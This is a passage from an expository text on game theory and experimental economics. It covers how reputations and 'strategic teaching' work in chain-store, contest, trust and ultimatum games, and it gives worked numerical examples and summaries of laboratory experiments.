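The incumbents in these games chose between two options, which is very different from how a firm sets prices. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) accept that weak incumbents fought early in the experiment by Jung and colleagues, but argue that such a simple design reveals little about actual markets. They describe a classroom experiment by Capra and colleagues in which firms competed in several markets and incumbents only sometimes gained a monopoly.

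In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) later had an incumbent and a possible entrant compete on price. The threat of price cuts after entry discouraged entrants and let incumbents charge monopoly prices. But the reduced prices were still above cost. An incumbent that still profits while undercutting a rival gives up less than one in the chain-store game, and may not need a reputation to make its threat believable.

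### The last few entrants

In equilibrium, ordinary incumbents should give way more often as fewer entrants remain, and should never fight the last one. Tingley and Walter found that incumbents fought early entrants less than the equilibrium predicts and later ones more. The late fighting, like punishment in the last round of a duopoly, suggests a motive other than teaching.

Ordinary mistakes would produce the same pattern. In the equilibrium of the eight-entrant game, ordinary incumbents always fight the first entrants and never fight the last, so errors can only reduce early fighting and increase fighting at the end. A mix of careless players and players who follow the equilibrium exactly would look, on average, like people who teach too little at first and then punish too long. Tingley and Walter note that some of their subjects cared less about earning as much as possible, and some kept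 playing badly even after gaining experience.

Attitudes to risk could also matter. Tingley and Walter's predictions assume that subjects care only about average earnings. They cite Camerer and Weigelt's analysis of a similar game, in which risk-averse entrants enter less often and ordinary incumbents back down less often in response. Risk aversion could explain some of the late fighting, but not the missing early fighting.

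The model can plausibly explain the fighting that Jung and colleagues observed without any planted strong incumbents. Experimenters control how many points a subject earns by fighting, but not whether the subject enjoys it, and Kreps and Wilson suggested that a tough incumbent might simply like being tough. In the one-round contests and duopolies, many later movers gave up earnings to hurt an opponent they would not meet again, so entrants have good reason to suspect that some incumbents would do the same. In the example above, believing there was a one-in-ten chance of facing such an incumbent would be enough to keep out all but the last three entrants.

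This answer can explain too much, because an experimenter who chooses the entrants' initial suspicion after seeing the data can fit many different patterns of entry and fighting. Kreps and Wilson similarly suspected that one could derive almost any behaviour from the theory by picking the right small uncertainty. They added that game theory provides no way to choose that uncertainty.

The suspicion is easier to test if experimenters measure it separately. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* reports an attempt that used one-shot games to estimate how many people are aggressive or honest by habit before fitting a model of teaching to repeated play. Camerer and colleagues had already fitted such a model to chain-store data, with incumbents who teach and entrants who learn from experience, and found that it predicted behaviour better than the hidden-type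 approach.

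## What a reputation is worth to a player who moves second

The incumbent in the chain-store game can only share or fight. In the contest for a prize of 144, the later mover can reply with any amount, and a reputation for harsh replies could be worth much more to it than to the incumbent.

Suppose the later mover could commit in advance to answering any investment x above 1 with 144 − x, and any other investment with its best response. If x is above 1, the two players together spend the whole prize, so each gets back exactly what it invested. If the earlier mover invests 1, the later mover's best response is 11. The earlier mover then earns 11 and the later mover 121, whereas each earns 36 in equilibrium.

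A player's commitment payoff is what it could earn by binding itself to a strategy that its opponent knows about. The payoff depends on the rule the later mover picks, as these four show (in whole units).

| Later mover's rule | Earlier mover invests | Later mover replies | Earlier mover earns | Later mover earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to everything | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 32 in reply to 16, and 144 to anything else | 16 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
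| 144 − x to any x above 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 121 |
| 145 − x to any x above 0, and 1 in reply to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 143 |

Under the last rule, any positive investment gives the earlier mover a small loss, so the earlier mover invests nothing and the later mover wins the prize by investing 1. The harsher rules also cut total spending, from 72 to 1, so the later mover gains more than the earlier mover loses.

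A firm that moves first can't do anything like this, because no investment it could commit to would earn it more than 36. The later mover's advantage is that its reply can depend on what the earlier mover did. The same is true in the duopoly, where a follower committed to answering any positive output from the leader with enough to push the price below cost would have the market to itself and earn 144, twice what the leader earns in equilibrium.

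Few players can bind themselves like this, but a patient player may still get close to its commitment payoff if others suspect that it always follows the rule.

### Counting surprises

The results of the chain-store models depended too heavily on which unusual type the entrants suspected. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that if players are patient enough and have the right small doubt about each other's types, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself. Schmidt discusses this dependence on the suspected type in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (1992), a working paper published in a journal the next year.

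*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gets around this by looking for the least a patient player could earn in any equilibrium, instead of solving for the equilibrium. The player meets a series of opponents who each play once and have seen all earlier play. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the player is a commitment type that always uses the strategy the player would most like to commit to.

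The argument works by counting surprises, much as Milgrom and Roberts counted fights. Suppose the later mover follows the 144 − x rule in every round, and earlier movers start with a 1% belief that it is committed to that rule. A committed player always follows the rule, so by Bayes' rule, the belief after each reply that fits 144 − x is the old belief divided by the probability the earlier mover had given to that reply.

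Call a reply a surprise if the earlier mover had given it a probability below 0.8. Each surprise multiplies the belief by more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. After 20 surprises it is at least 87%, and one more would take it above 100%, which is impossible. So there can be at most 20 surprises, however long the game lasts. In general, the limit is

log(prior) / log(threshold),

rounded down, and here the ratio is 20.6.

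A threshold of 0.8 is enough if earlier movers expect an ordinary later mover to best respond. An earlier mover who sees an 80% chance of the harsh reply and a 20% chance of a best response expects at most 7.2 from investing more than 1, compared with 11 from investing 1. If it thought the later mover might not reply at all, the threshold would have to be higher, and so would the limit on surprises.

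In the worst case, all 20 surprises come at the start, and the later mover earns nothing in those rounds and 121 in every round after. With a discount factor of δ, its discounted average payoff is therefore at least 121 × δ²⁰, where the average is scaled so that a constant payoff of 36 averages 36. This guarantee depends heavily on the later mover's patience and much less on the prior.

| Prior belief that the later mover is committed | Most surprises possible | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.95 | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.99 |
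|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 72 | 109 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 43 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 26 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 61 | 5 | 66 |

As δ approaches 1, the guarantee approaches 121 for any prior. It holds in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the earlier movers think they might be facing.

In the lecture notes *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) points out that opponents only have to expect the player to act as if it were committed to the rule, not believe that it is. The player doesn't have to follow the rule in every round of an equilibrium either, but because it always could, it can't earn less than the rule would give it.

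The guarantee is weak over the length of a laboratory experiment. Without discounting, a later mover who earned nothing for 20 rounds and 121 a round afterwards would need 29 rounds to average more than 36, but the fixed pairs in Hörtnagl and colleagues' experiment played 12. The actual number of surprises could be much smaller than the limit, though. If earlier movers were sure that every ordinary later mover best responds, one harsh reply would convince them that this one is not ordinary.

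The argument also depends on a public record. When partners are anonymous and change every round, an earlier mover can't look up how the later mover treated other people and has to learn from its own encounters.

### Replies that nobody sees

Fudenberg and Levine proved the result for games in which players choose simultaneously in each round, and noted that they had to modify it for other games. When one player moves after the other, a round shows only how the later mover replied to what the earlier mover actually did. Two later movers who would respond differently to an investment of 50 look the same until someone invests 50.

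Schmidt illustrates the problem with a buyer who decides whether to buy and a seller who then decides whether to deliver high or low quality. If the buyer doesn't buy, nobody finds out what the seller would have delivered.

A made-up example shows how bad this can be for the seller. A buyer gains 1 from high quality, loses 1 from low quality and gets 0 by not buying. The seller earns 1 from delivering high quality and 2 from delivering low quality, so its commitment payoff is 1. Suppose buyers think that 60% of sellers always deliver low quality, 1% always deliver high quality and the rest are ordinary. Even if every ordinary seller delivered high quality, a buyer would lose 0.2 on average, so the first buyer stays away. The second buyer has learned nothing about the seller and stays away too, as does every later buyer. An ordinary seller therefore earns nothing, however patient it is. If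 it could produce in every round and buyers saw the quality even when they didn't buy, it could keep producing high quality until they expected it and started buying.

This is less of a problem for a later mover who wants to deter investment. When entrants stay out of the market, they don't see whether the incumbent would have fought them, but the incumbent wanted them to stay out.

The unseen replies matter more when the later mover wants the earlier mover to invest a particular amount. Suppose the later mover gives up a little payoff by answering 36 with 41, so that the earlier mover would do slightly better by investing 16. If the earlier mover believes that the later mover would answer 16 with 40, it expects only 25 from investing 16 and stays at 36. It correctly predicts the reply to 36, but it never discovers its mistake about the reply to 16 because it never tries 16. The later mover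 keeps earning 35.7 instead of 64.

If the later mover follows a harsh rule and answers every positive investment x with 145 − x, the earlier mover loses money at any positive investment it tries and does better by investing nothing. It doesn't have to guess correctly how the later mover would reply to any other investment.

*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) gives upper and lower bounds on a patient player's payoff. As the player becomes more patient, both bounds generally converge on the best payoff the player could get by committing to a strategy in advance, provided that outcomes reveal the player's strategy statistically. Outcomes don't reveal how a player would reply to investments that nobody makes, so a rule for those replies fails this condition.

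### An earlier mover who also looks ahead

So far, each earlier mover has played only once. One that expects to meet the same later mover again might refuse to invest less, even when it is sure how the later mover will respond.

Schmidt gives an example in which both players do best by cooperating. Player one would earn 10 per round if it could commit to cooperating. Player two thinks there is an 80% chance that player one is ordinary, a 10% chance that it is committed to cooperating and a 10% chance that it is indifferent to all outcomes. In the equilibrium that Schmidt constructs, player two cooperates in 19 of every 20 rounds and holds back in the twentieth, so player one averages only 9.5. Player two knows that player one will cooperate in the twentieth round too, but it holds back because the indifferent type would respond to unexpected cooperation by never cooperating again. However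 patient player one is, it can't do better in this equilibrium. It can show that it always cooperates, but player two never cooperates in the twentieth round, so player one can't show how it would react if player two did.

This fear disappears if player two already gets the lowest payoff player one can force on it. Schmidt calls a game one of conflicting interests if the commitment player one would most like to make holds player two to that minimum. In such games, player one earns at least its commitment payoff in any equilibrium if it is patient enough relative to player two. In all other games, apart from trivial ones, the result fails for some set of doubts player two could have about player one.

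The chain-store game is one of conflicting interests, because an entrant that stays out earns 0 and an incumbent that always fights can hold it to 0. Schmidt gives the Cournot market as an example of a game that isn't. A firm there would most like to commit to the leader's quantity, which leaves its rival with a positive profit, although the firm could reduce that profit to zero by flooding the market. The Stackelberg market is a game of conflicting interests for the follower, because the follower's best commitment keeps the leader out entirely. The same is true for the later mover in the contest, whose harshest rule leaves the earlier mover with nothing.

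Player one must be more patient than player two because a patient opponent tests it for longer. For example, in the chain-store game with a = 2 and b = 1/2, suppose the same entrant (player two) decides in every round whether to enter, and believes that an incumbent that shares once will share forever. The entrant loses 0.5 if the incumbent fights, and with a discount factor of 0.9, permanent sharing is worth 5 to it. Entering is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the incumbent shares is above 1 in 11.

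| Entrant's discount factor | Enters if the chance of sharing is above | Most fights, starting from a 1% belief | Incumbent's discount factor must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plays once) | 1 in 2 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 11 | 48 | 0.977 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 101 | 462 | 0.998 |

The last column shows how patient the incumbent must be to break even when it has to go through all the fights first, losing 1 in each and then earning 2 a round. In every row, the incumbent has to be more patient than the entrant.

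Moving second is an advantage when the two players are equally patient. *Reputation in Long-Run Relationships* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2012) studies two such players, who move in turn and see each other's moves. Only one player's type is uncertain. If that player is patient enough, it gets close to the highest payoff that still leaves its opponent with at least what the opponent can guarantee itself. The result covers games of strictly conflicting interests and many games with some common interest.

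An earlier version, *Reputation with Long Run Players* (2008), explains why the order of moves matters, using a game in which both players earn 1 if each picks the good option and almost nothing otherwise. If they choose simultaneously, both can earn close to 0 for a very long time in equilibrium. The player without a reputation keeps picking the bad option because she fears that when she switches, her opponent will happen to pick the bad option, reveal himself as ordinary and then punish her. He is willing to pick the bad option now and then because he doesn't expect her to switch, so he loses nothing by doing so.

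If he moves second, he sees her pick the good option before he replies. He would then lose 1 immediately, and his reputation as well, by picking the bad option, so he doesn't. She can work this out, so she has no reason to fear that he will.

In the contest, played in whole units, this highest payoff is 143. The later movers in Hörtnagl and colleagues' fixed pairs averaged 39.8, closer to the equilibrium payoff without reputations than to 143. However, twelve rounds is a poor test of a result about very patient players. The result also assumes that the earlier mover is known to be ordinary and, in the 2008 version, that other kinds of unusual later mover are unlikely or easy to tell apart.

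Earlier movers in experiments may well be stubborn too. Atakan and Ekmekci (2013), in *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players*, find that if both players may be committed, play in most such games comes to resemble a war of attrition, like the fight between an incumbent and a single entrant who may both be tough. In one example from the 2008 version, both players earn 0 until one gives way, after which that player earns 1 a round and the other earns 2. If each is equally likely to be committed, neither expects to earn more than the 1 it could have had by giving way at once, because the expected loss from delay cancels the expected gain from winning.

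### Noise and short records

Even a patient player that gets its commitment payoff may lose its reputation in the end. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) shows this for games in which opponents see only a noisy signal of the player's actions. If the player has a reputation for behavior that isn't an equilibrium strategy for an ordinary player, opponents eventually learn that the player is ordinary.

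In one example, player one earns 2 by choosing T while its opponent cooperates, and 3 by switching to B. The opponent cooperates if it thinks T is more likely than B. If opponents see every choice perfectly, a single B reveals that player one isn't committed to T, so player one can have a reason to keep choosing T forever. With noise, a signal that suggests B may appear even when player one chose T.

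Suppose a bad signal follows T 20% of the time and B 60% of the time, and opponents expect an ordinary player one to choose B. If they are 90% sure that player one is committed to T, one bad signal lowers the belief to 75%. If they are 99.9% sure, it falls only to 99.7%, and they would stop cooperating only after seven bad signals in a row. When opponents are that sure, choosing B once gains player one 1 and barely lowers its later payoffs. Every ordinary player one will therefore choose B from time to time, and over a long enough period the signals reveal that it is not committed to T.

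This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, because a patient player's average payoff depends mostly on a long early stretch of the game, and the reputation can fade after that. The lottery contest would be a noisy setting of this kind if earlier movers learned only whether they had won, because a single loss doesn't show how much the later mover invested in reply.

A short record can also weaken a reputation, particularly one for deterrence. Suppose earlier movers see only the last ten rounds, and the later mover's harsh replies have persuaded them to invest 1. The later mover then has no need for harsh replies, and after ten rounds the record contains only investments of 1 answered with 11, which is also what an ordinary later mover would do. New earlier movers have no more reason to fear a harsh reply than the first ones had, so the later mover may have to rebuild its reputation.

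Reputations can survive even when records are short. Wolitzky describes a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which short-lived players decide how much to trust a long-lived one and see only its recent behaviour. The long-lived player exploits them as soon as its visible record is clean. Trust then recovers gradually and the cycle repeats. Reputations also last if opponents think the player's type might occasionally change, as when a firm gets new managers, because they never become completely sure what type it is.

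A later mover may also run out of time to build a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that the players' own actions can end, such as a currency attack that topples a central bank. If the game is likely to end before the player has used up the possible surprises, the player may never build a reputation. A firm that fights a price war to frighten off rivals faces this problem if the war could bankrupt it. With a 5% chance of bankruptcy in each round, the firm would last 20 rounds on average, which equals the number of surprises it might need in the contest with a 1% prior.

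## Games where later movers teach earlier movers to invest more

In the contests, duopolies and entry games, the later mover earned less when the earlier mover invested more, so a later mover who taught would try to reduce that investment. In other sequential games, such as lending, the later mover benefits from the investment. A borrower can act only after someone lends to it. If it looks ahead, it may repay a loan it could profitably keep so that lenders keep lending. Like an incumbent fighting an entrant, the borrower is teaching, but it teaches earlier movers to invest more.

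A later mover teaches the earlier mover to invest more if it gains from that investment, and less if it loses. We can tell which by working out what the later mover earns when it best responds to each possible investment. These earnings fall as investment rises in the two-player contest and the duopoly. But in the lending game that Camerer and Weigelt (1988) ran for *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, the borrower's earnings rise from 10 without a loan to 150 if it takes one and keeps the money.

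### Repaying a loan to get the next one

Economists call this a trust game. In Camerer and Weigelt's version, one borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to make a loan, and if they do, the borrower decides whether to repay it. Everyone sees what happened in earlier rounds. The table shows the payoffs, in an experimental currency called francs, for the sessions in which borrowers had a 33% chance of being honest.

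| What happens | Lender earns | Ordinary borrower earns |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, borrower repays | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, borrower defaults | −100 | 150 |

The experimenters gave honest borrowers different payoffs, so that repaying was their better choice in every round. Lenders knew the chance that a borrower was honest, but not which kind they faced. In some sessions, that chance was 10%.

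An ordinary borrower earns 90 less by repaying a loan than by defaulting on it. If lenders stop lending after a default, a borrower who defaults on the first loan earns 150 and then 10 in each of the other seven rounds, a total of 220. A borrower who repays seven loans and defaults on the eighth earns 570. Lenders gain too, since a repaid loan earns them 40 instead of 10.

Without honest borrowers, backward induction rules out all lending, just as it rules out fighting by Selten's incumbent. With some honest borrowers, Kreps and Wilson's reasoning about incumbents applies, with repaying in place of fighting. If the chance of repayment is q, a lender expects 40q − 100(1 − q) from a loan and 10 from refusing, so it lends if q is above 11/14, or 79%. Ordinary borrowers won't repay the last loan, so the last lender must be 79% sure that the borrower is honest. The lender before it must be only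 (11/14)², or 62%, sure, because ordinary borrowers sometimes repay to get the last loan. The first lender must be only 15% sure.

After many repetitions of the eight-round game, players behaved roughly as the equilibrium predicts, though borrowers repaid more often and later in the game than predicted. Borrowers defaulted more often as the last round approached. A dislike of cheating lenders would not explain this rise in defaults, because it would give borrowers no reason to repay less often in round 7 than in round 2.

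Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment with a "homemade prior", a belief that lenders bring to the laboratory. They estimated that lenders expected 17% of ordinary borrowers to behave honestly despite their payoffs. In the sessions with 33% honest borrowers, this raises a lender's initial belief that a borrower will behave honestly to 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67, or 44%. The table shows how often an ordinary borrower should default in equilibrium if it gets a loan after repaying all the earlier ones.

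| Round | Without a homemade prior | With a homemade prior of 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 35% | 15% |
| 6 | 42% | 42% |
| 7 | 56% | 56% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

The homemade prior delays the first defaults but has no effect after that. Camerer and Weigelt estimated it from the first round in which many borrowers defaulted, which is only a small part of their data. Still, their estimate was close to 17% both in sessions with 10% honest borrowers and in sessions where they included none and lenders did not know that honest borrowers had ever been part of the experiment.

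In *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, David Schmidt (1994; not the Schmidt behind the result on conflicting interests) re-estimated the model from every round. He assumed that players choose at random in some fraction of their decisions and estimated the fraction that fitted best. In the sessions without planted honest borrowers, the equilibrium without a homemade prior predicts no lending. Its best-fitting fraction was 100%, so it predicted choices no better than chance. With a homemade prior, the fraction was 48% in the first third of the repetitions and 19% in the last third. Schmidt concluded that such additions explain the departures from equilibrium quite well within each experiment, but that their estimated size varies between experiments.

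Lenders also occasionally lent to a borrower who had already defaulted. This never happens in equilibrium, where one default proves that a borrower is ordinary. Schmidt's alternative model adds a small chance that any choice goes wrong, as when a cheque gets lost in the post. If that happens in 10% of decisions, and repayment and default are then equally likely, honest borrowers default 5% of the time. Suppose that ordinary borrowers default half the time. A lender who is 99% sure that a borrower is honest is still 91% sure after a default, whereas one who is 50% sure drops to 9%. A borrower who has repaid many loans can therefore default once and keep most of their reputation for honesty.

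### Making default less profitable

A stricter test of the equilibrium is to change a payoff and see whether behaviour moves in the predicted direction. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) first ran the lending game with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and got similar results. They then lowered what an ordinary borrower earned by defaulting.

In equilibrium, borrowers do not repay more often when default earns them less, and lenders do not lend more often as a result, though we would expect both. Ordinary borrowers default just often enough to make lenders indifferent between lending and refusing, so how often they default depends on the lenders' payoffs, which Ochs and Neral did not change. Lenders lend just often enough to make borrowers indifferent between repaying and defaulting.

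Let D be the borrower's payoff from default. Repaying costs D − 60 now. If the next lender lends, the borrower can default then and earn D instead of 10. The borrower is undecided when the next lender lends with probability

(D − 60) / (D − 10).

The probability of lending is 64% when D is 150, and would be 44% if D fell to 100. When default becomes less tempting, lenders must lend less often, because otherwise every borrower would repay and lenders would learn nothing from repayment about who is honest.

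Borrowers changed their behaviour when the theory predicted they wouldn't, and lenders did not cut back as predicted. A homemade prior can't reconcile the theory with these results, because the formula for lending doesn't contain the lender's belief. Ochs and Neral's data also implied a different homemade prior from the one Camerer and Weigelt had estimated.

Their design differed from the original in ways that may matter. The game lasted six rounds instead of eight, and one lender stayed with the borrower for all six. That lender had a reason to teach too, for example by refusing all further loans after a default. The experimenters also repaid every loan on behalf of honest borrowers. These differences don't explain why the change in payoffs, which Ochs and Neral made within their own design, had a different effect from the one predicted.

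### Lenders who learn and borrowers who teach

In the equilibrium, lenders know the borrower's strategy and use it to revise their beliefs about what kind of borrower they face. In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer and colleagues proposed a model closer to teaching in the ordinary sense, in which some players learn from experience by a fixed rule and others know how those players learn and take advantage of it.

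A player who follows the rule, called an adaptive player, keeps a score for each available choice. This score is the choice's attraction, A. The player also keeps a number N that measures how much past experience the attractions rest on. After each round, it updates both:

new N = φ(1 − κ) × old N + 1

new A = (φ × old N × old A + weight × payoff) / new N

The payoff is what the player earned from the choice in that round, or would have earned by picking it. The weight is 1 for the choice the player made and w (between 0 and 1) for the others. If w is 0, the player learns only from what it earned. φ controls how much old experience counts. Attractions behave like averages of past payoffs when κ is 0 and like running totals when κ is 1.

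The player usually picks the choice with the highest attraction but sometimes picks another. A lender with two options lends with probability

e^(λA) / (e^(λA) + e^(λB)),

where A is the attraction of lending, B is the attraction of refusing, and λ measures how strongly the player responds to the difference.

Suppose the attraction of lending is 20, that of refusing is 10, and N is 1. Let φ be 0.9, κ be 0, w be 0.5 and λ be 0.05. The lender then lends with probability 62%. If the borrower repays, the lender earns 40 and N becomes 0.9 + 1, or 1.9. The attraction of lending becomes (0.9 × 20 + 40)/1.9, or 30.5. Refusing would have earned 10, which is weighted by w, so the attraction of refusing becomes (0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 10)/1.9, or 7.4. The chance of another loan rises to 76%. If the borrower defaults instead, the lender loses 100, the attraction of lending becomes (0.9 × 20 − 100)/1.9, or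 −43.2, and the chance of another loan falls to 7%.

In the experiments, each lender met the borrower once per eight-round game, but the example treats the lenders as one learner because they all saw the earlier outcomes. Lenders who play many such games can also learn that borrowers tend to default in round 8, and may refuse to lend in that round even if the current borrower has always repaid.

A sophisticated player uses this updating rule to predict what adaptive players will do. It also has a belief, possibly wrong, about how many other players are sophisticated. A sophisticated but short-sighted borrower can predict the next lender's choice perfectly and still default on its first loan, because it considers only the current round's payoff. A teacher compares whole plans for the remaining rounds and chooses the one with the highest total discounted payoff.

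Suppose the lenders are as above and a teacher has a loan in the second-to-last round. If it gets another loan in the last round, it will default. The table compares its two plans.

| Choice now | Earns now | Chance of a loan in the last round | Expected earnings in the last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | 60 | 76% | 117 | 177 |
| Default | 150 | 7% | 20 | 170 |

The teacher repays, though by a small margin. If it valued the last round at nine tenths of the current one, it would default.

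A second repayment affects the lender less than the first. If the borrower has repaid one more loan beforehand, N is 1.9, so each new outcome moves the attractions less. Another repayment raises the chance of a loan only from 76% to 80%, while a default lowers it only to 23%. A teacher in the second-to-last round would earn 182 by repaying and 192 by defaulting, so it defaults. An adaptive lender who has had good experiences is easier to cheat than the equilibrium's lenders, who never lend again after a default.

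In the same example, players also respond sensibly to Ochs and Neral's change in payoffs. If default earned 100 instead of 150, repaying would cost the borrower only 40 in the second-to-last round. With or without the extra repaid loan, the better chance of another loan would be worth more than 50, so the borrower would repay. Lenders would then see more repaid loans and lend more often.

### How well the teaching model fits

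We need to compare the teaching model with a rival that also allows for mistakes, because a single choice that a theory rules out is enough to reject it. The usual rival is quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose noisily, using the same formula with λ but with expected payoffs in place of attractions. With a λ of 0.05, a player picks an option worth 90 more than the alternative 99% of the time, and one worth 2 more only 52% of the time. It is an equilibrium because everyone correctly predicts how often the others will make each mistake. Players in this model don't learn, so nobody can teach them, but ordinary borrowers can still imitate honest ones.

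Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to repeated trust games and to beauty contests, in which each player chooses a number and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. The version with sophisticated players described and predicted behaviour better than the one with only adaptive players. In the trust games, the model with teaching predicted behaviour better than quantal-response equilibrium with hidden types.

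*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* used a larger dataset of about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-round trust and entry games. It also used a simpler learning rule with only one parameter to estimate, because the others are calculated from players' experience. For example, under this rule players forget faster when their opponents' recent behaviour differs from their opponents' past behaviour.

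The teaching model fitted modestly better than quantal-response equilibrium, and both fitted much better than chance. By the model's estimates, most players were sophisticated and became more so with experience. This is some evidence for teaching, but two models can fit almost equally well when both predict that borrowers repay in early rounds and default in late ones. The study's one-shot games give a better estimate of how many people are honest than Camerer and Weigelt had.

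The researchers also asked subjects what they expected others to do. These stated beliefs were extremely accurate but only weakly correlated with the beliefs implied by the model, so the model may predict lenders' choices without describing how lenders reach them. Lenders with accurate beliefs would also be harder to fool than adaptive ones, which would limit how much a borrower could gain by teaching them.

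The published version, Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, reports a clearer advantage for the model and includes eight previously unpublished sessions. The long-run players (borrowers and incumbents) could now be either short-sighted or sophisticated, and most were sophisticated. The model fitted much better than the standard equilibrium models, but it includes those models and quantal-response equilibrium as special cases, so it should fit the same data at least as well. The short-run players (lenders and entrants) became more sophisticated with experience, so the long-run players were teaching better-informed opponents as the sessions went on.

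### Withholding contributions from a free rider

A later mover who wants more investment can also punish low investment instead of rewarding high investment. It has this opportunity in a public good game, in which players pay separately for something they all benefit from. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, gave each of two players 17 tokens, which they could keep or put into a shared account. A player who contributes g tokens to a total of G earns

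50(17 − g) + t(68G − G²),

where t is 1.32 for the player who values the shared account more and, in one set of games, 0.89 for the other. Call them the high-value and the low-value player.

An extra token in the account is worth t(68 − 2G) to a player and costs 50. The high-value player therefore wants a total of 15 and the low-value player a total of 6. Each adds only what is needed to reach that total, so the earlier mover can exploit this by contributing nothing. If the high-value player moves first and does this, the low-value player adds 6, and they earn 1,340 and 890 respectively.

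The low-value player could teach the free rider by also contributing nothing. Both would then earn 850, so the lesson would reduce the teacher's earnings by 40 and the free rider's by 490. A high-value player who concludes that the other will never contribute earns the most by putting in 15 tokens. The low-value player would then earn 1,555, 665 more than it earned by topping up the account. Even if the teacher met the same person only once in eight rounds, a lesson that worked at once would, on average, make up the teacher's lost earnings in the next round.

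Gächter and colleagues ran the game with 192 students at the University of Nottingham, who kept their roles for 15 rounds. The computer randomly re-paired them every round, and players could not identify their partners. In a second set of games, the low-value player's t was 0.78, so that player wanted a total of only 2 tokens, and the high-value player was predicted to supply all 15 in either order of moves. The table shows average and predicted earnings in points.

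| Low-value player's t | Who moves first | Earlier mover, predicted | Earlier mover, observed | Later mover, predicted | Later mover, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | High-value player | 1,340 | 1,203 | 890 | 1,228 |
| 0.89 | Low-value player | 1,555 | 1,269 | 1,150 | 1,293 |
| 0.78 | High-value player | 1,150 | 1,164 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| 0.78 | Low-value player | 1,470 | 1,219 | 1,150 | 1,321 |

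In the three games where earlier movers should have been able to free ride, they shared the cost with later movers more evenly than predicted, and so earned less. Later movers gave them a reason to share by sometimes punishing them, contributing less than their own best response. This happened in 49% of games when the low-value player moved first and had a t of 0.89. Across all games with that t, 65% of these punishments followed contributions of 0, 1 or 2 tokens.

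Punishment was rarer when the high-value player moved first, occurring in 9% of games, although teaching would have paid well there. One reason is that the low-value player's best response is often already zero, so they cannot punish by contributing less. Another 31% of later movers rewarded the earlier mover by contributing more than their best response.

The results fit a wish to punish free riders better than a plan to teach them. A teacher should punish less as the end approaches, but in the last five rounds later movers departed from their best response as often as before, and more of those departures were punishments. This evidence is limited because a teacher might still punish in round 11 or 12, and Gächter and colleagues do not report the last round separately. They matched players with random partners to limit the effects of repeated play.

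Earlier movers also did not clearly learn to contribute more over time. Total contributions fell in the first five rounds and then levelled off. Gächter and colleagues argue that even selfish earlier movers would contribute if they expected punishment for free riding. This would explain why earlier movers contributed more than predicted from the start, but it would not show that being punished taught them to contribute more.

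The theory worked best in the game where the high-value player moved first and the low-value player had a t of 0.78. The later mover already got the investment it wanted and had no free rider to punish. Earlier movers could have gained by contributing less than 15 only if later movers had made up some of the difference, which they rarely did. By the last five rounds, earlier movers were earning 1,151, one point more than predicted.

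## Rejected offers: telling teaching from punishment

A later mover who refuses to contribute after seeing someone free ride may want to change that person's behaviour or only to hurt them. The ultimatum game makes these motives easier to study because the later mover can only accept or reject an offer, and rejection leaves both players with nothing.

In this game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. The share the proposer asks for corresponds to investment in a contest, because a larger share reduces what the later mover can earn. A responder who teaches would reject small offers so that proposers ask for less in later rounds.

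In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. But Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, report that responders very often reject offers below a quarter of the sum, and that the most common offer is often half. Proposers give much less in the dictator game, where the responder cannot reject, so part of their generosity in the ultimatum game comes from fear of rejection.

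### Why a single rejection is not teaching

Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10. Rejecting costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8. If the two meet only once and nobody else hears about the rejection, the responder cannot benefit from anything the proposer learns.

A rejection can benefit the next responder. In one experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher had ten proposers play ten rounds, each time with a new responder. Proposers whose last offer had been rejected raised their next one by 7% of the sum to be divided. If that sum were 10, a responder who rejected an offer of 2 would lose 2, and the next responder would get 0.7 more. Fehr and Fischbacher call such rejections altruistic punishment, meaning only that the act is costly and benefits someone else.

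One objection is that people bring habits from everyday life, where they meet again and hear about each other. Rejecting a low offer may usually benefit them there, and responders may do it in the laboratory without asking whether it still does. Fehr and Fischbacher's main experiment tests whether responders notice the difference.

### Responders with a visible record

Participants played ten ultimatum games over 10 units, each with a new partner. In one condition but not the other, proposers saw how the current responder had replied to earlier offers. In every game, the responder stated the smallest amount they would accept.

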